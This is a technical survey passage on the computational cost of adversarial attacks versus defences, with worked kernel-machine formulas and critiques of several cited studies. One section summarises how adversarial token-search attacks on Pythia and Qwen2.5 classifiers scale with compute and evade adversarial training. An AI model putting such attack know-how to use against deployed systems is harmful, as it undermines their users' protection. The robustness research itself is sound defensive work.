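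Adding layers slightly increased how long a network survived attack, mostly because a deeper network takes longer to run and therefore to attack. Training time rose much more, and the 18-layer network tended to score better than those with 50 and 152 layers. According to the earlier operation count, a larger network should lengthen training and attack by the same factor. Hardware may explain the discrepancy, because a small batch of 100 images can leave much of a graphics processor idle, so a deeper network might lengthen the attack by less than it lengthens training.

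Meyers and colleagues also found that every configuration did very badly against single-step attacks and PGD. Much of this follows from how they defined the score. Training for E epochs takes E pairs of passes per example, and an attack of I steps takes I pairs. If a share p of attacks succeeds, the attacker needs about 1/p attempts per success, so

TRASH ≈ E·p / I.

With ten-step PGD that always succeeds, the score is 1 after 10 epochs of training and 10 after 100 epochs. With a single-step attack, the scores are 10 and 100. An easily fooled network therefore counts as broken whenever its training took more epochs than the attack takes steps. A slower attack with the same success rate would make the same network look safer.

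Adversarial training would also make the score much worse. Seven PGD steps per update multiply training time by up to 8. On Mądry and colleagues' network for colour photographs, this training reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to about 54%. If training took 8 times as long, the defended network's score would be about 4.3 times worse than the undefended network's (8 × 0.54). Meyers and colleagues left adversarial retraining out of the experiment because of its run time, and use the score to argue that defences which greatly lengthen training may work against the defender. But the score doesn't count the inputs that a defence protects after the first failure, and the defender trains the network only once.

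TRASH is a version of the cost gap in which the attacker alters as many inputs as there are training examples. For an attacker who alters only one input, the gap is larger by a factor equal to the number of training examples, so a network trained on 48,000 images with a score of 1 would have a cost gap of about 48,000. The score can be used to compare how long networks take to fool per second of training, but the threshold of 1 has no particular meaning for security.

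### The cost-aware successor

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) converted the times into money and electricity in a follow-up, *Survival of the Cheapest*. They trained one network on three types of graphics processor and attacked it with a single gradient step, running 1,000 trials for each combination of processor and dataset. The attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Training cost at least about as much per image as the attack, and often more.

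Those costs are not directly comparable with the first study's. In the first study, Meyers and colleagues calculated training time per example by dividing the total by the number of examples. In the follow-up, they also divided by the number of epochs. A network trained for 50 epochs would get a score 50 times lower under the new definition, but the threshold is still 1.

The study's main result is that networks survived 20% longer on the Nvidia L4, a processor designed for running models, than on the V100, an expensive data-centre processor, while costing 75% less. However, the hourly prices in the paper, $0.81 and $2.55, imply a saving of 68%. The comparison also involved more than the processors, because Meyers and colleagues used the L4 to test a defence that changes the colour depth of the images. More importantly, an attacker who has the network's weights can run the attack on any machine,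 so the defender's choice of processor can slow down only an attacker who has to query the defender's system.

An earlier version, *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), focused on accuracy and found that newer hardware shortened training, but at a disproportionately high price. Both versions conclude that expensive hardware is a poor way to improve robustness. Neither reports the cost of an adversarially trained network.

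### Matching a stronger image attack

Pan and Yao's benchmark contains enough data for a rough estimate of matching cost, though it was not designed to measure it. The fastest method in the table has a robust accuracy of 54.0% under ten steps of PGD and 53.1% under fifty, so a fivefold increase in the attacker's computation lowers robust accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A defender could more than offset this loss by switching to FGSM-UAP, another single-step method, which starts from a universal perturbation. FGSM-UAP takes 728 seconds (40%) longer to train and has a robust accuracy of 55.8% under fifty steps.

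AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines several different ones, lowers the fastest method's accuracy from 54.0% to 48.6%. No method in the benchmark exceeds 50.5% under AutoAttack, so the defender would need a larger network, more data or a new method to get back to 54.0%. How much the defender must add to match the attacker therefore depends on how the attacker uses the extra computation. Running PGD for longer lowers accuracy only slightly, while combining different attacks lowers it by more than any defence in the benchmark can recover.

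### Language models

Howe and colleagues measured this trade-off more directly on language models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. The tasks included recognising spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched. They used the gradient-based attack, one that added random tokens, and one that built up a string of tokens from the most promising candidates.

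In each round of defence, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool, and continued training the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They increased the gradient-based attack from 8 to 64 iterations during training. Like adversarial retraining, this method keeps the altered inputs, but each round starts from the current weights instead of fitting a new model.

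A backward pass counts as twice as many operations as a forward pass. The defender's total includes training and the search for altered inputs. The search probably accounts for most of the defender's total, because each iteration of the gradient-based attack tests many candidate replacements. The attacker's total covers only one input.

For the attacker, more computation kept paying off. If κ is the attack computation and ρ the success rate, the results roughly follow

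ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10ᵇ · κᵃ,

where a and b depend on the model and the task. When successes are rare, doubling the computation multiplies the success rate by about 2ᵃ. The relationship held before and after adversarial training. PGD on images soon stops improving, but the search for tokens showed no such limit over the range that Howe and colleagues tested.

At a fixed model size, the attacker had an advantage because the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate grew proportionally more slowly than the defence computation. On a plot with logarithmic axes, it followed lines with a slope s below 1, so it grew in proportion to the defence computation raised to the power s. If s were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much computation to keep up with a doubling by the defender, while the defender would need four times as much to keep up with a doubling by the attacker.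 Attacking more inputs raises the attacker's total computation but doesn't change the slope, so this advantage, unlike the gap between attack and defence computation, doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

The slope was lower still when the attack differed from the one used in training. The models had trained against adversarial tokens at the end of the text. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect may have to train against several kinds, which adds to the matching cost.

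Increasing model size helped the defender relative to the attacker, but size alone did not reliably protect models. Without adversarial training, increasing Pythia's size reduced attack success on film reviews from almost 100% to under 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues note that their defence could be more efficient. Other researchers search for harmful changes in a model's internal representation instead of its text, which takes less computation per example and might raise the slope. The finding that attack gains more from added computation therefore applies to the form of adversarial training that Howe and colleagues used, and may not apply to others.

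### How far scale can take image classifiers

Debenedetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, fitted trends relating robust accuracy on images to training computation. By 2023, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had risen to 71%, from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network, largely through bigger models and longer training. But adversarial training gained less from additional computation than ordinary training did. Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing some of the best published results, which changed noticeably with small differences in training setup.

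Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) estimated separately how network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificially generated images affect accuracy under attack. They found that earlier record-holders had split their computation poorly between network size and data. With a better split, they beat the previous record using 20% less training computation, and their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their fitted trend rises slowly above that and levels off at about 90%.

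That limit comes partly from the altered images themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the images no longer looked like their original class, so their original labels were wrong. More training computation shouldn't be expected to fix these errors, so beyond about 90% the matching cost is infinite for any classifier that judges images as people do.

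The 74% figure may also be somewhat too high. Pan and Yao point out that leading models train on hundreds of millions of generated images, and that with so many, the training data may resemble the test data too closely. Their own benchmark allows no extra data and uses a much smaller network, and its best result is 50.5%. Most of the difference between the two figures is therefore due to larger networks and more data, and defence overhead does not include the resources these require.

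Scores on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are harder to compare because researchers use different perturbation budgets. Wong and colleagues reached 43% in 12 hours with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, while free training took about 50 hours. Teymourian and colleagues reached 18.6% under AutoAttack on a 100-class subset with a budget of 8. The larger budget makes the second task much harder, even with a tenth as many classes.

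None of these studies included a kernel machine for comparison. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth published timings of support vector machines and of neural networks in the same year, but they used different attacks, defences and measures of cost for each, so the results can't show which kind of model has the wider gap between the costs of attack and defence.

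## Kernel methods with an exact inner maximisation

The search for the worst change to each example slows down adversarial training. With a kernel machine, a formula can replace this search, but only for an attacker who moves the example in feature space instead of altering the input. Against this attacker, training takes about as long as it would without a defence. This is the strongest reason to think that defending kernel machines takes little extra computation.

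### The formula for the worst case

A kernel machine is linear in its feature space. Its output is the dot product f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is the position of input x in that space and f also stands for the model's weight vector. If an attacker adds a vector d of length at most δ to φ(x), the output changes by ⟨f, d⟩. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the output changes by at most δ‖f‖. The attacker can reach this maximum with a d of length δ that points in the same direction as f or the opposite one.

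Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply this to models that predict a number and have the squared loss (y − f(x))². The attacker pushes the output further from y in whichever direction it already errs, and the worst loss is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

With the hinge loss of a support vector machine, the attacker lowers y f(x) by δ‖f‖. The worst loss is then

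max(0, 1 − y f(x) + δ‖f‖),

which is the version that Wu and colleagues use. The squared length of f is the sum of αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of stored examples. It is the same for every input, so the defender needs to compute it only once for a given model.

The earlier machine with one feature has σ = 1 and stored examples at 0 and 2, with weights +1 and −1. Its squared length is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.135 = 1.73, so ‖f‖ is 1.315. At x = 0.5, with true label +1, the output is 0.558 and the hinge loss is 0.442. If δ is 0.297, the attacker can lower the output by 0.297 × 1.315 = 0.390. Without any gradient steps, this gives a worst hinge loss of 0.832 and a worst squared loss of 0.693, the square of the worst hinge loss. The squared loss without an attack is 0.196.

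### The older link to regularisation

The term δ‖f‖ resembles the penalty on the size of f in an ordinary support vector machine. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the two are closely related. They considered a machine that minimises

c‖f‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The same machine also minimises the worst total hinge loss against an adversary who moves the training examples in feature space by a total distance of at most c. The usual penalty on ‖f‖² gives the same solutions if c is adjusted. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) notes that researchers had already found links of this kind for problems other than classification. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes one for the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values.

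In the proof, the adversary uses the whole allowance on one example that the model already misclassifies. That example's hinge loss is positive, so it rises by the full c‖f‖, and spreading the allowance over several examples can't do more harm. This requires a misclassified example, so Xu and colleagues assume that no linear boundary in the feature space separates the training data. With a Gaussian kernel, a separating boundary always exists unless identical inputs have different labels. When one exists, the penalty is only an upper limit on the harm.

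In the theorem that Xu and colleagues used to explain why regularised classifiers tend to be more robust, the adversary has one budget, c, for the whole training set. In adversarial training, the attacker can use the full budget on every example. With c = 1 and 10,000 examples, Xu and colleagues' adversary can move each example by only 0.0001 on average. Protecting each of n examples against a move of δ could take a penalty as large as nδ‖f‖, which they regard as overly conservative. Adversarial training puts δ‖f‖ inside each hinge loss, so examples far enough on the correct side of the boundary add nothing to the total loss.

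Ordinary regularisation is therefore a weak defence at the usual settings. Yadav and colleagues also found in experiments that the size of the penalty mattered little for robustness until it was very large, and a penalty that large reduced clean accuracy. They point out that Xu and colleagues offered no empirical evidence of robustness.

### From an input budget to a feature radius

A real attacker changes inputs, so the defender has to choose δ large enough to cover those changes. The squared distance between two inputs in feature space is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). For a Gaussian kernel and two inputs a distance r apart, this is 2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²). A defender who wants protection against input changes of Euclidean length up to r therefore sets

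δ = √(2 − 2 exp(−r²/2σ²)).

With r = 0.3 and σ = 1, this gives δ = 0.297, as in the worked example. φ maps every input the attacker can reach into the ball of radius δ around φ(x), so no real attack can cause a higher loss than the formula gives. In the example, the attacker's best real move is from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives a hinge loss of 0.761, so the formula's 0.832 is slightly too high.

The formula can also certify individual inputs. If y f(x) is larger than δ‖f‖, no change within r alters the label, however long the attacker searches. The input at 0.5 passes this test, since 0.558 exceeds 0.390. For inputs that pass, matching a longer attack takes no extra computation. PGD training of a network gives no such guarantee. However, Wu et al. and Ribeiro et al. both measure robustness by running attacks and don't report how many inputs can be certified for their models.

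The kernel has to vary smoothly for the ball to cover input changes without being very large. Xu and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others. Under that kernel, any change to an input moves it by √2 in feature space, as far as replacing it with a different input would.

Two published versions of the conversion contain errors. Xu and colleagues state that, for kernels that depend only on distance, the ball and the real input changes have the same worst case. A machine with one stored example of weight 1, attacked at that example, is a counterexample. Its output there is 1, the highest it can be for any input, but the ball lets the attacker raise it to 1 + δ. Wu and colleagues restate the theorem correctly, as an upper limit.

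Ribeiro and colleagues use δ where δ² belongs when they convert a feature radius back to an input radius for the Gaussian kernel. For δ = 0.1, their formula gives protection against changes of up to 0.32σ, about three times the correct figure of 0.10σ. Their experiments set δ directly, so they don't depend on the conversion.

### Training times for support vector machines

The training method of Wu and colleagues, adv-SVM, adds one random feature to the model for each training example it draws and shrinks the coefficients of all earlier features. When the example's worst-case loss is positive, the shrinking factor is

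1 − γ(1 + δC/‖f‖),

where γ is the step size and C the weight given to the training loss. Setting δ to zero gives the ordinary version of the algorithm, known as doubly stochastic gradients. The defence therefore adds one term to each update. The reported fall in computation from O(n²d) to O(td), which is too optimistic by the earlier operation count, comes from the random sampling and benefits ordinary training just as much.

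Wu and colleagues proved that the method's squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. They tested it on six two-class image tasks with 12,000 to 200,000 images each, using 1,024 random features and one pass through the data. The table shows the version with a constant step size, which was usually the more robust of the two they tried. PGD took ten steps with a budget of 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model.

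| Task | Training time (min) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 9.1 → 7.2 | 99.5 → 99.4 | 97.1 → 98.5 | 93.4 → 96.2 |
| Digits 8 and 9 | 7.5 → 8.1 | 99.7 → 99.6 | 98.1 → 98.7 | 83.4 → 89.4 |
| Digits 0 and 4, large set | 50.1 → 56.6 | 99.5 → 99.5 | 97.8 → 99.2 | 89.4 → 95.5 |
| Digits 6 and 8, large set | 57.1 → 58.6 | 99.7 → 99.5 | 97.5 → 98.8 | 91.6 → 94.8 |
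| Photographs of cars and trucks | 18.0 → 18.7 | 75.7 → 75.2 | 63.3 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 51.8 |
| Photographs of dogs and horses | 20.7 → 20.4 | 80.7 → 80.6 | 65.6 → 67.9 | 62.4 → 65.4 |

*Each entry gives ordinary training first and adv-SVM second.*

The defence overhead averages 1.0 over the six tasks and ranges from 0.8 to 1.1. This variation is probably noise, since Wu and colleagues list five running times between 18.0 and 23.5 minutes for the ordinary model on the cars and trucks task alone. For networks, the overhead was about 5 to 7 with PGD training and about 1.3 to 1.6 with the fastest single-step method.

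An exact inner maximisation doesn't guarantee fast training, however. Wu and colleagues also ran an older adversarial method for linear support vector machines, which has a formula for the worst case too. It took 671 minutes on the cars and trucks, 37 times as long as ordinary kernel training, probably because they had implemented it in a general-purpose package for convex problems.

On the digits, adv-SVM removed a large share of the errors that attacks caused. For 0 and 4, the error rate under Carlini–Wagner fell from 10.6% to 4.5%. The results on the photographs were weaker. The 51.8% accuracy on cars and trucks is barely above the 50% that a classifier would get under any attack by giving every picture the same label. The undefended SVMs also kept most of their accuracy under PGD, so the defence could add little on the digits.

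The radius may have been too small for the attack. The theorem behind adv-SVM covers changes measured by Euclidean length. If the PGD attack used the max norm, as is usual, it could change all 3,072 values in a colour photograph by 8/255 each, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 55 times 8/255. A ball built for a Euclidean budget of 8/255 would cover only a small part of the changes the attack could make.

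### Repeated ridge regression

Ribeiro and colleagues solve the squared-loss version by turning it into a series of ordinary fits. Their method relies on the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of [ a²/η + b²/(1 − η) ],

where the minimum is at η = a/(a + b). Let a be the error |y − f(x)| and b be δ‖f‖. If η is fixed for every example, what remains is a weighted sum of squared errors plus a multiple of ‖f‖². This is kernel ridge regression. The algorithm fits such a model, updates each η from the new errors, and fits again until the result settles. In the worked example, a is 0.442 and b is 0.390, so η is 0.53. The two terms are then 0.368 and 0.325, which add up to the 0.693 found earlier.

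Each fit takes O(n³) operations, and the method usually needs only a few fits, so the defence overhead is about equal to the number of fits. It could be lower once tuning is included. In their tests on clean data, Ribeiro and colleagues tuned ordinary ridge regression over 20 combinations of five kernel widths and four penalties. For the adversarial method they used a default δ and tuned only the width, so the two methods would need the same number of fits if the adversarial method took four refits per width. This comparison is rough, because they report no training times and a careful programmer could reuse much of the work between the four penalties.

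The default δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When the target values are pure noise, the slope a kernel model can fit to them shrinks at about the same rate, so this radius is enough to stop the model from fitting noise. It can be set without knowing the noise level, whereas the best penalty for ridge regression depends on that level. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend the default for clean data and a fixed radius for protection against a fixed attack.

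They tested both on five datasets. The scores below are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse. The attack changes each feature by up to 0.1.

| Data | Examples | Ridge regression | Default δ | δ = 0.1 | Input-space training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution and mortality | 60 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.49 |
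| Diabetes progression | 442 | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.37 / 0.16 |
| US crime rates | 1,994 | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.21 |
| Age of abalone | over 4,000 | 0.57 / −0.16 | 0.57 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.57 / −0.11 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 0.38 / −0.17 | 0.39 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.38 / −0.15 |

*Each entry gives the score without an attack, then the score under attack.*

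On Abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from its measurements, ridge regression under attack did worse than always predicting the average age. Training with δ = 0.1 raised the score under attack from −0.16 to 0.30 but lowered the score on clean data from 0.57 to 0.38. The default radius achieved more than half of that improvement with no loss on clean data. On crime rates and diabetes, the default radius did better than δ = 0.1 even under attack, so a larger radius isn't always a stronger defence.

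### When the ball is too large

Yadav and colleagues object that this protection is often over-conservative. Real inputs occupy only a thin curved surface in feature space, so most points in the ball don't correspond to any input, and guarding against them reduces accuracy.

The machine with stored examples at 0 and 2 shows how large the error can be. At x = −3 its output is 0.011, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can lower it by only 0.007. The formula allows a drop of 0.390, 57 times as much, which would reverse the label. The attacker would actually have to move the input by 4 to reach the boundary.

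In training, a ball that is too large can leave nothing to learn. Take two equally common classes and let D be the distance between their centres in feature space. For any f, the average of y f(x) over the training examples is at most ‖f‖D/2, so the average worst-case hinge loss is at least

1 − ‖f‖D/2 + δ‖f‖.

If δ is D/2 or more, this loss can't fall below 1. A model that outputs zero everywhere already has a loss of 1, so minimising the loss doesn't favour a model that classifies anything.

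With a narrow Gaussian kernel, D/2 can be very small. If 10,000 training examples all lie many σ apart, D/2 is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and a budget of only 0.01σ makes training pointless. Yet a machine that stored every example with its label as the weight would still classify the training examples correctly after a perturbation of σ. A wider kernel reduces the problem but makes the boundary less flexible.

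In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, their feature-space method beat training on altered inputs even against input-space attacks, which that training is meant to stop. They suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. Solving it exactly could well be more useful than solving the input-space problem poorly, even though it represents the attack less accurately.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Ribeiro and colleagues' input-space training barely worked. On Abalone it scored −0.11 under attack, compared with −0.16 for ridge regression with no defence, and on crime rates the two scored the same. Training against the right attack should have made a visible difference if the optimiser had come close to the solution. The paper also gives the input-space training budget as 0.05 in the text but 0.1 in the results table. The result therefore shows that feature-space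 training is a better practical choice than one weak alternative, but leaves open how it would compare with input-space training done well.

The evidence is also narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues tested only regression, on fewer than 5,000 examples per dataset, and left classification to future work. Wu and colleagues used much larger datasets but only two classes at a time. The formula extends to more classes, since an attack can reduce the correct class's lead over any other class by at most δ times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. With many classes, the defender would have to compute many such lengths.

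A network has no direct equivalent of this defence, because its hidden layers change with every update, while a kernel's feature space is fixed before training. The network's output is linear in the values of the last hidden layer, so the same formula gives the worst change to those values within a given radius. But a radius that covers a given input budget at the start may be far too small later, and training can make any fixed radius harmless by scaling up the hidden values. The defender would have to keep measuring how much the hidden layers magnify a change to the input, which would undo some of the formula's saving in computation.

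## Both kinds of model timed on the same machine

With the feature-space formula, defending a kernel machine takes about as long as training it, but most work on networks defends against changes to the raw input. Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines against that kind of change too, and timed both families on the same graphics processor. By their figures, adversarial training takes far longer relative to attack for kernel machines than for networks, the opposite of what Meyers and colleagues conjectured in 2024. They also found that many kernel machines resist attack fairly well without adversarial training, so a defender might be able to skip it.

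### Data, models and attacks

Most of the experiments use Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of the MNIST digits). All three contain small greyscale images in ten classes. Yadav and colleagues trained some models on all ten classes and others on each of the 45 possible pairs of classes. They ran smaller tests on SVHN (photographed house numbers), five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, and three tabular datasets.

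The neural networks were a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called LeNet, and the much larger WideResNet. The kernel machines were support vector machines (hinge loss), kernel ridge regression (squared loss) and kernel logistic regression (logistic loss). Each used either the Gaussian kernel or the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), which drops sharply as soon as two inputs differ. For every model, the researchers kept the settings with the best clean accuracy on held-out data, so they didn't tune the undefended models for robustness.

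They attacked the image models with 100 steps of PGD, each a tenth of the budget, and with Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adapts its step size. They reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. Budgets below are in the max norm on the 0–255 pixel scale unless stated otherwise.

### A gradient penalty instead of a search

The representer theorem doesn't cover exact adversarial training against input changes, so Yadav and colleagues estimate the output at an altered input from the slope at the original one. A change δ alters the output by about ∇f(x)·δ. Within a max-norm budget ε, this is at most ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. For a linear model, the slopes are the weights and the estimate is exact.

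A fall in the output never raises the logistic loss by more than the fall itself. For two classes, the researchers therefore minimise

Σ [ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The second term is a gradient penalty, which discourages outputs that change quickly with the input. This problem is convex, unlike the exact one.

In the small kernel machine with stored examples at 0 and 2, the slope at x = 0.5 is −0.93, so a budget of 0.3 gives an estimated drop of 0.28. The true worst drop is 0.32, and the feature-space formula gives 0.39. At x = −3, the estimate is 0.010 and the true worst drop is 0.007, while the formula still gives 0.39. The slope estimate is much closer than the formula at x = −3, but it underestimates the drop at x = 0.5, so the method can't certify any input as robust.

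The penalty also does not depend on how confident the model is. When y f(x) is 3, a small drop in y f(x) raises the logistic loss by only about 5% of the drop, but the penalty includes the full drop. This may help explain why the defended kernel machine had the lowest clean accuracy of all the models on Fashion-MNIST.

Because the objective now includes slopes, the solution needs extra terms:

f(x) = Σ [ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · G(x, xᵢ) ],

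where G is the gradient of the kernel with respect to the stored example. With a Gaussian kernel, each extra term is zero at its own example but has a slope there, so training can use it to flatten the output around an example without changing the output at that point. A two-class machine for images of 784 pixels stores 785 numbers per example instead of one.

The training algorithm stores a perturbation δᵢ for every example. In each update it draws 128 examples, uses the prediction errors to correct their α values, and subtracts a multiple of δᵢ from βᵢ. It also moves δᵢ one step up the gradient of f and clips each entry to [−ε, ε]. This resembles a PGD step, except that the algorithm reuses the perturbation the next time it draws the example. Shafahi and colleagues' free training avoids a long inner search in a similar way.

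With ten classes, β has an entry for every example, pixel and class, or 470 million numbers on Fashion-MNIST. Yadav and colleagues proved that the linearised problem has an optimal solution in which each example's β is one pattern of pixels multiplied by one weight per class. Such a solution can be stored as only 48 million numbers. The updates break this structure, so every epoch or two the algorithm projects the model back to a nearby one that has it. This projection is a non-convex problem, which the algorithm solves approximately.

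The method needs a kernel with second derivatives, so it can't use the Laplacian kernel, which was the more robust choice for support vector machines.

### Training times

Yadav and colleagues give approximate times for training one model on Fashion-MNIST.

| Model | Two classes, ordinary → adversarial (s) | Overhead | Ten classes, ordinary → adversarial (s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 40 → 300 | 7.5 | 300 → 900 | 3 |
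| LeNet | 40 → 120 | 3 | 240 → 720 | 3 |
| Kernel logistic regression | 5 → 900 | 180 | 30 → 86,000 | 2,900 |

*Overhead is adversarial training time divided by ordinary training time.*

Kernel logistic regression trained eight to ten times faster than the networks in ordinary training, but adversarial training was slower for the kernel machine. With ten classes, adversarial training took about 24 hours for the kernel machine and 15 minutes for the fully connected network.

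The networks' overhead of 3 is lower than the 5 to 7 calculated from other groups' figures for PGD training. The difference could come from the number of attack steps used in training, which Yadav and colleagues don't report. Small networks can also leave a fast processor partly idle during ordinary training, which would make the overhead look smaller. Across the three image sets, adversarial training of the fully connected network took 15 to 30 minutes, so its overhead may reach 6.

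The difference in training time is smaller when tuning is included. The researchers list 16 combinations of settings for the adversarially trained fully connected network, which would take four hours at 900 seconds each. They tried only two kernel widths for the ten-class kernel machine, which takes two days. The kernel machine therefore takes 12 times as long with tuning, compared with 96 times as long for a single training run. The ratio falls partly because people are willing to try fewer settings when a model takes a day to train.

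### The cost gaps

Attacking a ten-class network took 15 to 30 minutes, and attacking a ten-class kernel machine took 15 to 20. These times cover all the perturbation budgets, 11 of them above zero. Yadav and colleagues don't say how many images they used for the timings, but it was presumably the full test set of 10,000.

| Model, ten classes | Ordinary training ÷ attack | Defence overhead | Cost gap |
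|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.17–0.33 | 3 | 0.5–1 |
| LeNet | 0.13–0.27 | 3 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Kernel logistic regression | 0.025–0.033 | 2,900 | 72–96 |

*The attack covers the whole test set at every budget.*

The ratio of adversarial training time to attack time is roughly 70 to 240 times as large for the kernel machine as for the networks. For the networks, adversarial training took no longer than the whole attack. If the attack took equally long for each image and budget, adversarial training took 55,000 to 110,000 times as long as attacking one image at one budget for the fully connected network, and 8 to 10.5 million times as long for the kernel machine.

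The neural networks took longer in ordinary training, as Meyers and colleagues expected, and the two kinds of model took about the same time to attack. But defending the kernel machine added many times more time than the difference in ordinary training time.

The two-class results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Every two-class attack took less than two minutes, so the gap is at least 7.5 for kernel logistic regression, 2.5 for the fully connected network and 1 for LeNet. If all three attacks took the same time, the gap for kernel logistic regression would be three times the gap for the fully connected network.

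But the ranking depends on the defence. If feature-space training still had an overhead of about 1 with ten classes, the kernel machine's gap would be around 0.03, well below the networks'.

### How much of the time comes from the code

Adversarial training for networks has been optimised for years, whereas the kernel method is new and its running time looks much longer than its arithmetic requires.

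For a Gaussian kernel, the second derivatives that the method uses are

K(x, x′) · [ I/σ² − (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ/σ⁴ ],

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this by a vector takes only a few operations per pixel, because the program never has to build the 784 × 784 matrix. One two-class update compares 128 examples with about 12,000 stored ones and needs perhaps five multiplications per pixel for each pair, or 6 billion in total. All 500 updates then need about 3 trillion. A modern graphics processor can do that in seconds, even allowing for some inefficiency, but training took 900 seconds. Memory traffic may account for part of the difference. Still, a two-class overhead of 180 probably reflects the software more than the problem.

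A more basic difficulty with the ten-class version is the projection. Each projection allows up to 100 refinement steps, and each step uses EigenPro to solve a system of equations over the whole training set, which may take up to 100 passes through the data. One projection can therefore take 10,000 passes, compared with ten for the rest of the training run. Yadav and colleagues found that projecting every two epochs worked about as well as projecting every epoch, which suggests that fewer projections might be enough. A defender could also try leaving them out, since the objective is convex without the structural constraint and the program already holds all the β values between projections. The researchers don't report an experiment without projection.

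It's also unclear which run took 24 hours. The paper describes it as having a projection "at every step", but the models whose accuracy it reports had one every epoch or two. If a step means a single update, those models took less time to train. The 86,000 seconds is how long one group's first implementation took, so it's a poor guide to how long the method needs in principle.

### Robustness without adversarial training

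Slow adversarial training matters less if a model is already robust without it. Yadav and colleagues found that robust accuracy generally fell more slowly for kernel machines than for ordinary networks as the attack budget grew. The table shows models without adversarial training.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST: clean | ε = 8 | ε = 20 | KMNIST: clean | ε = 8 | ε = 20 | ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
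| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 | 3.9 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 | 13.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 | 12.5 |

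*Accuracy in per cent under PGD.*

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines beat LeNet by 24 to 46 percentage points at a budget of 8. The results on KMNIST are more mixed. Both networks beat all four kernel machines at a budget of 8, and LeNet also beats the Gaussian support vector machine at 20. The paper's claim that kernel machines are "consistently more robust" than ordinary networks is therefore too strong.

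Yadav and colleagues make their boldest claim when comparing undefended kernel machines with defended networks. They report that on KMNIST, at a budget of 40, Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and the adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%. If so, a model that trains in about 30 seconds is far more robust than networks that took 12 minutes or more to defend.

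The 73.4% may belong to the *adversarially trained* version of Gaussian logistic regression. In the paper's appendix, that model has 77.6% at a budget of 32 and 66.6% at the largest budget, 55, and linear interpolation between those points gives 73.8% at 40. Other numbers in the same sentence don't match their labels either. The sentence lists 16.2% for the Gaussian support vector machine, but the appendix has 3.9%. It also lists 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression, which is the appendix's figure for Laplacian logistic regression.

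If this label is right, a day of adversarial training improved the kernel machine's robust accuracy by perhaps half a percentage point at that budget, and was unnecessary. If the 73.4% belongs to the defended model, the training did work, but we lose the best evidence that kernel machines can do without it.

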